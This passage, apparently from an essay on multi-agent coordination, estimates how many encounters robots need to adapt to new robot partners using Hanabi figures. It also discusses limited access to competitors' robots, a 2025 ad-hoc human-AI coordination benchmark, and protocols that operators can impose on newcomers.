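The Hanabi figures would be impractical for a single robot that learns only from real encounters. If it met a new kind of robot 50 times a day, it would need about 55 years to collect a million encounters. A fleet of 1,000 robots that pooled their data would need 20 days, provided that early mistakes did little harm. If another new type appeared every week, even the fleet would fall behind. A robot that needed only a few thousand encounters could collect them alone in a few months.

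Access may be a greater obstacle than time. In the Hanabi experiments, researchers had the partners' policies and could run many games in parallel. A company that meets a competitor's robot can usually only watch it. The company could train an imitation of the robot and practise with that, but the imitation would be reliable only in situations the real robot had already faced. If the company's own robot then changed its behaviour, the competitor's might respond in ways the imitation had not learned. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a 2025 Hanabi benchmark, recreates part of this difficulty by limiting the data available for adapting to human-like partners, but those partners keep the same policy throughout the test.

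Operators of deployed systems have options that most of these games rule out. They can agree on a protocol, require newcomers to announce what they are about to do, or keep an unfamiliar machine at a distance until they have tested it. These measures reduce how much an agent has to infer from others' behaviour, but they work only if the newcomer's owner cooperates or someone can enforce the rules.
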